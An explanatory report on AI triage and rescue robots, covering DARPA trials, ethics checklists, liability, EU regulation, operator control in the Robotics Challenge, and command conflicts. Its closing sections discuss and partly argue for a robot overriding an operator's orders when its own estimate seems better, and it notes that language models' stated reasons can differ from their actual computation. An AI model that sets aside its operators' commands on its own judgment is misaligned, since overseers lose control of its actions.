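British military medics tried DARPA's tools in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes tests of how much weight medics give to merit, affiliation, and the length and quality of a casualty's remaining life. Participants decided whether to delegate to another "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI. Hiding this keeps prejudice against machines out of the result, but a medic who would delegate to a like-minded colleague might still refuse to delegate to a program. The announcement did not include results.

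Even a strong willingness to delegate wouldn't show that delegating is wise. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person should weigh shared values against the software's accuracy and capabilities. A medic might prefer a robot that shares their view on moral desert to one that detects severe bleeding more reliably, and casualties would die as a result. In the Moment's experiments measured trust, so they can't show which robot saves more people.

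Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans to choose between equally accurate types of AI, and most preferred one with human-like reasoning for decisions about medical allocation. This doesn't necessarily mean that the public would prefer a medic's judgment to a protocol, because the researchers described that AI as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person", which could also describe a good protocol.

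### Care that depends on who is on duty

If the software copies the judgment of whichever medic is in charge, two people with the same injuries may get different treatment on different days. For example, the robot might send help to the thief on Monday and to the bystander on Tuesday, when a medic with a high merit focus is in charge. Neither casualty chose the medic or knows the medic's views.

Supporters can reply that human medics already fill the gaps in a protocol differently, and that the programme is meant for cases in which trusted experts disagree. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the people the software is modelled on as "trusted humans", so an agency could choose an experienced medic instead of copying whoever was working. The software also expresses a hidden leaning as a number that the agency can inspect and change, which is hard to do with a person.

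This reply is convincing about variation between medics, but copying one medic's profile also increases the reach of that person's views. Suppose three of an agency's ten medics would put merit above a somewhat worse injury. If each medic treats a tenth of the casualties, that preference affects 30% of them. If the agency instead picks one medic at random and loads that profile into every robot, the average is still 30%, but there is a 30% chance that the preference becomes policy for every casualty.

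Some attributes also shouldn't be adjustable. For example, the First Geneva Convention forbids an army to make an injured enemy wait because a medic scores high on affiliation. Measuring these tendencies is still useful because it could show medics a bias they hadn't noticed. For a working robot, an agency could fix merit and affiliation at zero and let medics adjust only whether to search or stay, within limits set by the protocol. The agency would lose some of the extra trust that comes from a close match, but that effect appears to be weak, and equal treatment is worth that loss.

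### The ATRACT checklist

ATRACT, the British battlefield triage project, is firmer about who should come first. *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, gives the example that a badly wounded civilian should have priority over a less seriously wounded allied soldier. The system must also not discriminate by race, sex or age.

The checklist has eight headings: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, reliability, beneficence, justice and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). Developers mark each as done, partly done, not done or not applicable, then write a detailed account as an audit trail. Several items would affect the design of any triage robot. Medics must be able to reject its recommendation or repeat the assessment, and both operators and casualties should understand that AI is involved. The team must also consider whether the drone might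 give away the casualty's position to an enemy.

Many items state an aim without a test for meeting it. A developer can meet the requirement for an override by putting a button on the screen, even if a medic with forty casualties never has time to press it. It would be more useful to require that medics in a timed exercise notice and correct a set share of deliberately wrong triage categories.

The checklist also describes military triage as based on both clinical need and the chance of survival, but elsewhere it requires priority for the most seriously wounded. These criteria can put different people first, as they did for the three casualties in the car park. The checklist doesn't resolve this conflict, so someone still has to choose a rule before an engineer can implement it.

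### Who is responsible

Lee and colleagues describe ATRACT as decision support and leave "ultimate legal and ethical judgements" to the human operator. That is reasonable when a medic can examine the casualty before acting on the drone's advice. It works less well when the medic can't check, and hardly at all when software decides without supervision. Harbers and colleagues warn that when an unsupervised robot makes a mistake, it may be unclear whether the operator, the developer or the manufacturer is to blame.

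Suppose a robot reports that a man in a stairwell has no severe bleeding. A medic treats two other people first, and the man bleeds to death. Several people may have contributed to his death.

The operator is at fault if they drove the robot away before it finished measuring or ignored a warning that its lens was dirty. The medic is responsible for how they used the robot's report. They should have checked the casualty themselves if they had a minute to spare and a reason to doubt the report. But it would be unfair to blame them for trusting the list if they had forty people to see, because the list was meant to save them from checking everyone.

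The incident commander answers for using the robot's reports to direct medics at this site, and for how many medics were there. The agency bought the robot, trained the staff and approved the robot's settings. If the agency chose a high threshold for reporting bleeding in order to reduce false alarms, it accepted that the robot would miss some people, and the man may have died even though everyone at the site followed instructions.

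The maker answers for defects and for what it told the agency. The University of Pennsylvania's bleeding detector did no better than chance. If a company sold a detector like that without disclosing its performance, the company would deserve most of the blame. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes claims against makers easier. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets a court presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence. A victim's family wouldn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

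Matching the software to a medic adds one more person who might be held responsible for the ranking. But the medic only answered questions about imaginary casualties, made no decision about the actual casualty, and may be off duty when the robot uses their profile. Whoever approved the profile should answer for its use. This is one reason to require a named person in the agency to sign for the ranking rule before the robot is deployed.

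### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes extra duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, prioritizes those dispatches, or triages patients in emergency healthcare. A robot that suggests triage categories probably counts as patient triage, and software that decides which collapsed building a crew goes to first probably counts as dispatch. A robot that only maps voids probably counts as neither.

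The Act also exempts some listed systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. A maker might claim this exemption for a robot that reports a breathing rate and leaves the medic to assign the triage category. The claim would be weaker if the medic's screen sorted casualties by that rate.

Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep automatic logs and design the systems so that people can oversee and override them. Agencies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. For a rescue agency, that would be a natural time to consult the public about the ranking.

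These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's triage drone would be exempt even if a civilian company built it. However, the Act's preamble says that a military system comes under the rules if it is used for civilian or humanitarian purposes, even temporarily. An army that lent its robots to an earthquake response inside the EU could therefore bring them within the Act, so it would have to prepare the paperwork in advance.

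### Medical-device law

Medical-device law already applies, and having a medic make the final decision doesn't exempt a robot. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017), software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or monitoring an injury. The same radar might therefore fall outside the regulation if the maker sells it for detecting whether anyone is alive under rubble, but inside it if sold for measuring breathing to assign a triage category.

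The regulation puts software in class III, the highest class, if decisions based on the software's information could cause death, and in class IIb if they could cause a serious deterioration in health. Triage software would probably be in one of these two classes, and both require an outside body to check the product before sale. That requirement would make the software high-risk under the AI Act's rules for regulated products.

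In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act (2016) excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. The software must let the professional independently review the basis for its advice, and it must not analyse medical images or signals from a sensor system. A robot that turns camera and radar data into a triage category would probably fail the second condition, so it would still be a medical device.

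The makers therefore need medical evidence, including tests on real casualties as well as staged ones.

### Records for an inquiry

An inquiry into the man's death in the stairwell would have to establish what the robot measured, what the software made of it and what the medic saw. Lee and colleagues' checklist covers part of this. It calls for developers to be able to trace which data and which model or rule produced each recommendation, and to record false positives and false negatives after human checks. For a rescue robot, a full record would contain:

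- the original pictures, sound and sensor readings, with times and positions
- the software version, its thresholds and ranking rule, and who approved them
- every category and ranking that the software produced, including ones it later replaced
- what the medic's screen displayed at each moment, and every correction or override
- the operator's commands and the areas the robot had not searched
- what medics found when they examined the casualty, and what happened to the person afterwards

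The original readings are the most valuable item because investigators could rerun the software on them with a different threshold and see whether it would have detected the bleeding. The robot should transmit copies of its records whenever the radio allows, since they would otherwise be lost if it stayed in the rubble. The last item is the easiest to forget, but without it nobody could tell whether a ranking was right.

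A language model's written reasons are weaker evidence of how it reached its answer than they appear. Keswani and colleagues cite research showing that these explanations often differ from the computation that produced the answer. In Hu and colleagues' system, the software picked its explanation at random from the runs that gave the winning answer. An inquiry would learn more from all ten votes, or from the attribute scores and distances in Kitware's later method.

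Detailed records also conflict with what rescue workers want. Harbers and colleagues conclude that the benefits of collecting personal information in a rescue usually outweigh the harm, provided that the information stays within professional rescue organisations and is used only for the rescue. An inquiry meets neither condition, because it needs to show the information to outsiders for a different purpose. Rescuers may also fear that footage of their mistakes will end up in court, and some might switch the camera off. An agency could reduce that risk by deciding beforehand who may see the recordings and for what purpose. It also has to decide how long to keep them, because the AI Act's minimum for logs is generally six months and an inquiry into a death may not have started by then.

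## How much should the operator control?

Operators can fairly be held responsible for a robot's mistake only if they had a chance to prevent it, but that doesn't require them to steer the robot constantly. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster robots that ran from 2012 to 2015, operators caused many of the failures, but no robot could have managed without them.

### Ways to divide control

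Direct driving, or teleoperation, works even in places the robot's designers didn't anticipate, because the robot doesn't need to understand its surroundings, but the operator needs a good picture and quick reactions.

An operator who chooses goals says what to do and leaves the movement to the robot. Most teams in the Robotics Challenge worked roughly like this. The operator marked a valve on a camera image or in a 3D laser scan, and the software calculated how to reach it.

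When an operator approves plans, the robot shows its plan and waits. Many teams displayed a "ghost", an on-screen copy of the robot that acted out the planned movement. The operator could look at it from several angles and correct a footstep before the robot took it.

The operator can also leave the robot alone and take over only when it fails. This requires the least attention, but somebody has to notice the failure, since the robot won't alert the operator to a failure it hasn't detected. Boston Engineering (2022), which led an independent study of the competition, describes robots that went through the motions of grasping a valve that was actually beside the hand, because their 3D picture was out of date.

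Finally, the software can blend the operator's command with its own.

Operators rarely want to be stuck with one level of control. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) reports that operators wanted to switch quickly between five levels, from moving single joints to selecting whole tasks.

### When blending helps

The usual blending formula is a weighted average:

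command = (1 − α) · operator's command + α · robot's command

With α = 0 the operator drives the robot directly, and with α = 1 the robot drives itself. Guarded motion amounts to switching α from 0 to 1 just before a collision would occur.

Suppose the operator and the software are both guiding a robot's hand to the same door handle. The operator's typical error is 10 cm, because the video lags, and the software's is 5 cm. If the errors are independent and neither leans to one side, the blend has a typical error of

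√((1 − α)² · 10² + α² · 5²)

The error is smallest at α = 0.8, at about 4.5 cm. This blend is slightly better than the software alone and much better than the operator alone. An equal blend gives an error of 5.6 cm, which is worse than the software alone.

The calculation assumes that the operator and the software are steering toward the same handle. If the operator steers left around a pillar and the software steers right, an equal blend drives the robot into the pillar. The software therefore has to infer the operator's target and keep α low until that inference is fairly certain. Blending suits tasks where the target is obvious and the operator's input is shaky or delayed, but it is a poor way to choose between two casualties.

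### The Robotics Challenge

DARPA started its Robotics Challenge after the Fukushima disaster, where existing robots had achieved little. It held a simulated round in June 2013, trials with real robots that December, and finals in California in June 2015. In the finals, a robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Each task earned one point, and none involved finding casualties.

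The operators sat where they couldn't see the robot, and DARPA restricted the data link for the indoor tasks to encourage autonomy. Each of the 23 teams had two runs, and the better one counted.

Three teams completed all eight tasks at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals. South Korea's KAIST won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. An unathletic person had needed about two minutes in informal tests beforehand. In their account in Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2018), the organisers count 26 falls in 46 official runs, 14 on the first day and 12 on the second. Some robots fell more than once in a run, so fewer than 26 runs included a fall.

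CHIMP, built by Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue team, was the only robot that got back up by itself after falling. IEEE Spectrum reported that people rushed in with a gantry to hoist up the others that fell on the first day. The rules allowed this with a penalty of at least ten minutes. Such help might be impossible in a contaminated building. Atkeson and colleagues, who competed as team WPI-CMU, wrote that "humans rescuing robots is not acceptable".

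### Operators' mistakes

Atkeson and colleagues asked the other teams what had gone wrong. They found that each of the top six teams had made at least one major operator error, leading to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset (when people step in to reposition the robot). They counted teams rather than errors, so their results don't show how many of the 26 falls operators caused.

Atkeson and colleagues were partly trying to settle an argument between two teams about speed. CHIMP's operators had gone as fast as they could and their robot fell, while WPI-CMU had gone slowly and its two-legged robot stayed up. The researchers found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast. Instead, time pressure led operators to make mistakes, even after months of practice.

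They concluded that the cheapest way to improve the robots' performance was to reduce operator errors. They recommended simple screens with few options, an "undo" function where possible, and a stop button much larger than the go button. They based the conclusion about cost on experience and didn't compare the costs of different improvements. The reports were also voluntary, and the researchers call their own observations anecdotal in Spenko and colleagues' book.

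"Operator error" is hard to define too, because if one wrong click can topple a robot, the interface designer shares the blame. Software faults also caused falls or poor performance for three leading teams, although all three had tested extensively on copies of the course. The recommendation still holds, because a better interface reduces the harm from a wrong click whoever is at fault.

### Software that stops the robot

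WPI-CMU's main protection was software that froze the robot when it was about to push itself over. It tracked a quantity called the corrected capture point, which for a robot standing on level ground is roughly

position + speed × √(height / g) + push × height / weight

Position, speed and height are those of the robot's centre of mass, g is gravitational acceleration, and the push is the sideways force between the robot and whatever it is touching. If the point came too close to the edge of the area covered by its feet, the robot stopped its arms and kept its balance.

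For a robot of about 177 kg with its centre of mass one metre up, a drift of 10 cm per second moves the point about 3 cm. A steady push of 60 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6 kg object, moves it about 3 cm more. An operator watching delayed video could easily miss both.

*No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) reports that the software prevented two falls at the finals. In one case, the robot's right forearm failed as it began cutting the wall. The arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operators then moved it to safety by remote control. The team lost the point for that task but carried on with the next. It scored 14 of a possible 16 points over the two days, and was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or a reset.

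The software didn't catch everything. On the first day, the operators noticed that a foot had landed across two concrete blocks and stopped the robot themselves. The team also switched the protection off while the robot climbed out of the vehicle, because a good reaction was too hard to program there. In a real collapse, freezing could be the wrong response if the floor were giving way.

The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which came second, used a similar measure differently. Its operators heard beeps when the robot's balance was off by about 2 cm, and the arms stopped automatically at 4 cm. IHMC reported that operators no longer had to check every movement three times for collisions. Its robot also walked faster and fell less often, which the team attributed to a change in the operators' attitude. This suggests that a safeguard can save time as well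 as prevent accidents, although it is one team's account of its own system.

### Giving the robot a goal

Team TROOPER, led by Lockheed Martin, wanted the operator to do much less. The company's *Trusted Remote Operation of Proximate Emergency Robots (TROOPER)* (2015) describes software that accepts a goal such as "holding the drill" and works backwards. To hold the drill, the robot must be within reach of it. To get within reach, it must know where the drill is. To find the drill, it must stand somewhere with a view of the shelf. The software continues until it reaches conditions that are already true, then shows the operator the resulting chain of tasks for approval.

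The robot also estimates how likely the chain is to work. For a goal it hasn't yet reached,

confidence = lowest confidence among the conditions × confidence in the step itself

Suppose the robot is 90% confident that it knows where the drill is and 80% confident that it can reach the drill, and that grasping normally works 95% of the time. Its confidence that it can grasp the drill is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. If its confidence falls too low during the task, the robot asks for help. The operator can pause the sequence of actions, move the hand into place by direct control and let the robot continue.

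Using only the lowest figure is optimistic when several conditions can fail independently. In this example, multiplying all three gives 68%. The team also set the confidence in each step by hand, so the robot could be wrong about when it needed help. An agency could replace those settings with success rates from practice runs.

TROOPER finished 18th with two points. Lockheed Martin blamed unreliable low-level control and time lost on the driving task, not the planning software. Its robot never got past the valve, so the finals hardly tested the longer chains. The result does show that a good planner is of little use if the robot can't reliably carry out the steps.

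### Did more autonomy help?

*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) provides a check on the teams' own explanations. The researchers watched all 23 robots on the course and sat in the control rooms of the 20 teams that agreed to take part in the study. They split each task into smaller steps and compared the teams' performance with how they controlled their robots. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the work between operator and robot, and when their screens combined several kinds of sensor data in one view.

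Boston Engineering's report on the study found little connection between success and the amount of autonomy, and the results of individual teams also suggest this. MIT Technology Review contrasts the German team NimbRo, which had nine people controlling its robot during different tasks, with MIT, whose operators could point to an area and let the robot plan its own actions. TRACLabs deliberately kept the operator as involved as possible.

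| Team | Robot | Operator's role | Points | Time to last point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NimbRo | Legs with wheels | Direct control, shared among nine people | 7 | 34:00 |
| MIT | Atlas (two legs) | Indicates targets, can take over | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | Atlas | Directs each task, backed by an automatic stop | 7 | 56:06 |
| TRACLabs | Atlas | Involved as much as possible | 5 | 49:00 |
| TROOPER | Atlas | Sets a goal and approves the chain | 2 | 42:32 |

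The robot's body may have mattered more. Robots that could stand stably on wheels, tracks or four legs fell in 2.4% of their attempts to move around, compared with 10.3% for the others. NimbRo may therefore have been fast more because of its wheels than because of its nine operators. The Atlas teams make a fairer comparison, but each made only two runs, which is too few to separate the effect of the control method from luck and breakdowns.

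The study also can't show how a fully autonomous robot would have done, because every robot fell somewhere between full remote control and full autonomy. Most used software for balance and a person to identify objects.

Among well-trained teams, those that let operators preview a movement in simulation before the robot carried it out were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that didn't. This was the only interface technique the study compared that showed a statistically significant difference. Strong teams may have been more likely to build such a preview, so the preview itself probably explains only part of the difference.

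### One supervisor and many robots

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge (2018–2021), teams sent groups of robots underground to find objects, including manikins that stood in for survivors. Only one person on each team could direct the robots and see their data during a run. In the final, the two best teams each correctly reported 23 of 40 objects in an hour. The robots were often out of radio contact and had to explore unfamiliar tunnels largely by themselves, so the results were much stronger evidence for autonomous search than anything in 2015.

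How many robots one person can handle depends on how long each can work alone. If a robot works for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the upper limit is

robots = 1 + (time working alone / time needing attention) = 1 + 4/1 = 5

That assumes the robots take turns perfectly. If their requests come at random and vary in length, a standard queueing model gives a less cheerful picture:

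| Robots | Working on average | Waiting for the operator | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 28 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 75 seconds |

Adding the two robots increases the average number working by only one and more than doubles the wait. A delay of 75 seconds hardly matters when a robot is mapping a corridor, but it matters a great deal when the robot has just found someone bleeding heavily. The software should therefore put requests about casualties ahead of requests about stuck wheels. The model also leaves out the time an operator needs to remember what each robot was doing.

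The DARPA Triage Challenge added medics, who worked alongside the robots in 2025 and 2026. A medic with both hands on a wound can't approve a route or correct a robot's footstep, but they can ask for information, such as another measurement of a casualty's breathing, and leave the driving to the robot or its operator. The robots that did best alone didn't win the 2026 final, so an agency should test how well a system helps its medics separately from how well it works alone.

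### Trusting the robot too much

A supervisor with several robots has less time to question each one, and people can trust a robot even after seeing it make mistakes. In a 2016 study at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a robot guided 26 volunteers through a building before an alarm sounded and smoke filled the corridor. All 26 then followed the robot, although half had seen it guide people badly minutes before.

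Those volunteers were following a robot in what looked like an emergency. A trained operator supervising one from a control room might be more sceptical. But an operator who has approved fifty good plans in a row may barely look at the next one, and then the approval step takes time without adding any safety. Errors that look normal are the hardest to catch. The healthy-looking readings from the University of Pennsylvania's pulse software would have given a supervisor no reason to step in.

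### Where control matters most

The case for more autonomy is strongest when the radio connection is poor, when operators are scarce, or when a task, such as keeping the robot balanced, requires faster reactions than a person can manage through a video link.

Closer operator control makes sense where the software is likely to have to handle something new. In 2015, KAIST had trouble because the drill bit at the finals was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The teams also knew the type of door and the size of the valve in advance, and nobody has that kind of information about a collapsed building. Software has improved since then, as the underground competition showed, but finding a way through a tunnel is still easier than moving rubble off a person.

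A rough calculation can show when an extra check is worth making. It saves time on average if

chance of failure × share of failures the check catches × time lost per failure > time the check takes

If each fall loses ten minutes and a check catches half of the remaining falls, then at the 2015 fall rates the check is worth up to 0.103 × 0.5 × 600 = 31 seconds per attempt for the less stable robots, but only seven seconds for the stable ones. An operator should therefore watch a walking robot closely and mostly let a tracked one drive on its own.

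Some mistakes in a rescue, such as wrongly reporting that a void is empty, do far more harm than a ten-minute delay. It is therefore worth spending a minute looking through the pictures, even if the software is right 99 times out of 100.

In the collapsed apartment block, the operator could tell the tracked robot to measure the still person's breathing and let it choose its own route. The robot should stop by itself if it starts to tip, and the operator should be able to take the controls if it gets caught on a cable. Rescuers should decide whether the robot leaves that person to go towards the knocking, as long as it can communicate with them.

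## Whose command should a robot follow when commands conflict?

In the collapsed apartment block, the medic wants the tracked robot to stay beside the person lying still, and the search team leader wants it to go towards the knocking. Both have good reasons, but the robot can't do both at once. Other conflicts can arise on the same mission, and they need different answers.

| Conflict | Example | Who or what should settle it |
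|---|---|---|
| Two operators disagree | One steers towards the knocking, the other back to the still person | A lock that lets only one of them steer, and a supervisor who picks the task |
| An operator contradicts the commander | The commander has closed the east stairwell, and the operator drives in | The commander |
| A new order contradicts a standing order | Going deeper would use the battery power reserved for the way back | Whoever has authority to change the standing order |
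| A casualty pleads against an order | A trapped man begs the robot not to leave | The medic or team leader, after hearing him |
| The robot's estimate contradicts its operator | The operator picks the left passage, and the robot's map shows it blocked | Usually the operator, after a fresh look |

### One supervisor, several agencies

Emergency services try to prevent conflicting orders through unity of command, in which each person has one supervisor and takes assignments only from them. *Unity of Command*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), adds that people assigned to an incident stop reporting to their everyday boss. The command structure deliberately differs from every agency's own, because differences in job titles and organisation had caused confusion at earlier incidents.

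If the robot operator reports to the search team leader, the operator should drive towards the knocking, and a medic who objects should go to the head of the whole rescue team, who is above them both. This settles the matter quickly, but the answer depends on the operator's place in the organisation chart, not on what the two casualties need. An agency that buys robots for triage might do better to put the operator under the medics once the robot has found someone.

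At a large disaster, several agencies may share command. FEMA's *Lesson 2 Overview* describes this arrangement, called Unified Command, in which no single person is in charge. The agencies' commanders set objectives together and can assign equipment regardless of who owns it, but each person still has only one supervisor.

A shared robot can get contradictory orders even if everyone follows these rules. If the police and the fire brigade each have a working control station for the same robot, the two operators can send it opposite commands while each correctly obeys their own supervisor. Problems can also arise when one service lends a robot to another. The joint command can assign a police drone to the fire brigade in a minute, but the police tablet may still hold the control rights, and the drone may still have a police rule that sends it home at a certain battery level. The firefighter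 now in charge of the search may not know about this rule. Someone should therefore transfer the control rights and review the standing orders whenever a robot changes hands.

The agencies also need to agree on whether the borrower may risk losing the robot. A fire commander might be willing to lose it to find out whether a void is occupied, but its owner may have no replacement.

### Locks and ranks

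The usual technical solution to competing operators is to let only one of them steer. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, part of the programming guide for its Spot robot, describes a "lease" that has one owner at a time. The robot rejects movement commands from anyone else, but other stations can still see its camera images, so a medic can watch without interfering. The owner's station must keep sending a signal, and if the signal stops for long enough, another station can take over. A person can also forcibly take the lease, though Boston Dynamics reserves this for someone who knows what they are interrupting.

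*Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024), which draws on lessons from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, describes a stricter lock that only its holder can release. This protects an operator during a difficult manoeuvre, but if the operator's computer crashes, nobody else can take over the robot unless the lock also has a time limit. Operators who can't talk to one another also need to see which robots are in use. The interface in *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026) turns a robot red while someone else is actively controlling it.

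Locks don't help when operators have incompatible goals, which *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) lists as a separate source of conflict. For example, two operators with a robot each can still send the robots into the same narrow corridor from opposite ends.

Another approach is to rank the operators. SAE International's *AS5710A JAUS Core Service Set*, a communication standard for uncrewed vehicles, lets one control station have exclusive control, which a station with higher authority can take away. Each station has an authority number, and according to OpenJAUS's *AccessControl*, a reference page for the standard, a station can displace the current controller only if its number is higher. If the fire and police commanders have the same number, the robot therefore stays under the control of whoever asked first, which is a poor way to settle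 a disagreement between agencies.

Ranking can also give control to the wrong person. The incident commander knows more about the whole site, but the operator knows that the robot is balanced on a loose slab. The commander should be able to change the robot's task without taking over the steering. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) offers a useful way to write such rules, although it deals with requests between robots. It separates the authority to request a task, carry it out and override other work, and specifies which requests the system must record. In the apartment block, the medic could have the right to request a breathing measurement, the operator the right to accept the request, and the team leader the right to override either of them.

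None of this helps if the commander's order never reaches the robot's software. Commanders mostly speak to people by radio, so a robot cannot detect that its operator is disobeying the commander. But if the robot's map shows that the east stairwell is closed, the robot can stop at the boundary and ask whether the commander has lifted the closure.

### Orders that expire

The time limits in Boston Dynamics' system and the JAUS standard end a station's control of the robot, but individual orders can have time limits too. The order "Measure the breathing for one minute, then go towards the knocking" would give the medic a measurement and delay the search by only a minute. If the medic told the robot to stay, it might wait there until somebody remembered to release it.

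Steering commands should expire much sooner. An instruction to turn left that arrives ten seconds late may refer to a corner the robot has already passed. Each command could carry the time of the picture the operator was looking at, so the robot can reject the command if the picture is too old.

Standing orders have no end time, so a new order will sometimes contradict one. The newer order is usually based on more recent information, which is a reason to follow it. But commanders give standing orders partly to prevent hasty decisions under pressure, and an operator who hears knocking could easily be tempted to use the battery power reserved for the return. The robot should therefore point out the conflict before it moves and show who can lift the standing order.

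Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a robot with a simple version of this distinction. A supervisor can give it ordinary orders, but certain goals are reserved for an administrator. A rescue agency could reserve changes to the battery limit in the same way.

### Why the robot shouldn't split the difference

Averaging two operators' commands can steer a robot into an obstacle that both were avoiding, as can blending an operator's command with the software's. For example, a robot 50 cm wide might be heading towards a pillar one metre wide and two metres ahead. If one operator steers 30° to the left and the other 30° to the right, either course would clear the pillar comfortably, but their average is 0°, which takes the robot straight into it.

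Giving one operator more weight doesn't help much. With a 70/30 split, the robot heads 12° to the left:

0.7 × 30° − 0.3 × 30° = 12°

After two metres the robot has moved 43 cm sideways (2 × tan 12°), but its centre needs to be 75 cm from the centre of the pillar to get past. One operator would need about 84% of the weight to clear the pillar, which would leave the other almost no say.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found such collisions in simulation when the second command came from the robot's own software, even with a nearly perfect human operator. Engineers do use equal weights in practice. The remote-control system in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) weights the commands of the operator and the obstacle-avoidance software at 50% each.

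In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) attributes the problem to software that contributes only its single best path, and so can't account for a path on the other side that is nearly as good. His alternative keeps several safe paths available and looks for one that suits the operator. If the operator prefers the left, the robot takes the safe path on the left. The same reasoning applies to tasks, because a robot that stops halfway between two casualties helps neither of them.

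### Obeying someone who makes mistakes

A robot that always obeys will repeat all of its operator's mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse this cost with a mathematical model. A person knows what they want, and the robot has to learn it from their orders. At each step, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The person usually orders the best action but sometimes slips:

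P(order *a*) ∝ exp(value of *a* / β)

The person almost never errs when β is close to zero and gives random orders when it is very large. If one of two actions is worth one point more than the other, the person orders the better one 88% of the time when β = 0.5 and 62% when β = 2.

The robot works out which preferences would best explain all the orders so far, then takes the action that fits those preferences. Milli and colleagues call the resulting gain the autonomy advantage:

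advantage = average value of the robot's action − average value of the ordered action

The advantage is zero for a robot that always obeys. A robot that has a correct model of the person and makes the best possible use of the orders provably never has a negative advantage on average. Its advantage is positive unless always obeying is the best policy, which is true only if the person never errs. The robot can do better than obeying because a long record of orders shows a pattern that a single slip doesn't change. If a medic has sent the robot to the quieter casualty 49 times and then sends it to the louder one in a similar situation, the fiftieth order may be a mistake.

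The medic may also have noticed something the robot's model leaves out. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features the person cared about from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful. The robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

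A rescue robot's model will always leave something out. The search team leader might order the robot away from a casualty because a crane is about to lift the slab above them, and if the model doesn't include cranes, the order will look like an error. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes an experiment with a similar problem. Operators gave the robot a destination and then left the route to look around, for example at a hazard sign. The software treated these detours as poor driving and took over. The operators found this intrusive and took control back.

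Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period to catch such gaps. In their test, the robot obeyed the first ten orders whatever they were, while checking whether its model could explain each order taken separately. If the model often couldn't, the robot kept obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

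Their model only partly fits a rescue. It assumes that the person and the robot see the same situation and that the robot is unsure only about what the person wants. In a collapsed building, the operator and the robot will often want the same thing but disagree about the facts, because the robot's sensors are at the scene and the operator's information may be out of date.

### Left or right

A simple example shows how much the age of the operator's video matters. The robot reaches a fork where one of two passages leads to the person knocking. The robot's software picks the correct passage 70% of the time. The operator picks it 85% of the time with live video but only 60% with old video. Their errors are independent.

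When the operator and the robot disagree, exactly one of them is right. With live video, only the operator is right in 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5% of all cases, and only the robot is right in 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5%. The operator is therefore right in 25.5 / (25.5 + 10.5) = 71% of the disagreements. The second and third columns of figures use the same calculation.

| | Live video | Old video | Old video, robot less accurate than assumed |
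|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's accuracy | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Robot's accuracy | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| How often they disagree | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Operator right when they disagree | 71% | 39% | 60% |
| Correct passage if the robot always obeys | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct passage if it follows its own estimate | 70% | 70% | 50% |

The robot should obey the operator when the video is live. When the video is old, the robot finds the right passage 70% of the time if it ignores the operator and 60% of the time if it obeys. But the 70% figure might come from a training site, and dust or unfamiliar rubble could reduce the robot's accuracy to 50%, no better than chance. The robot would then do better to obey. If 70% and 50% are the only possibilities, the robot should ignore the operator only if 70% is more likely than 50%.

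When the operator and the software disagree, whichever is more accurate overall is right more often, even if their errors aren't independent. The assumption of independence affects only how much more often. If a shadow misleads both, for example, they make the same mistake and don't disagree.

The consequences of a mistake can matter more than who is more likely to be right. An operator may want the robot to stay with a casualty when its software recommends leaving. When the video is old, the software is right in 61% of disagreements. The robot should still stay if wrongly leaving is more than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly staying (0.61 / 0.39).

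The robot can also ask. When it disagrees with an operator who has old video, it could stop, send one new photograph and let the operator choose again. If the second choice is as accurate as one made with live video, the overall success rate is

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.46 × 0.85 = 81%

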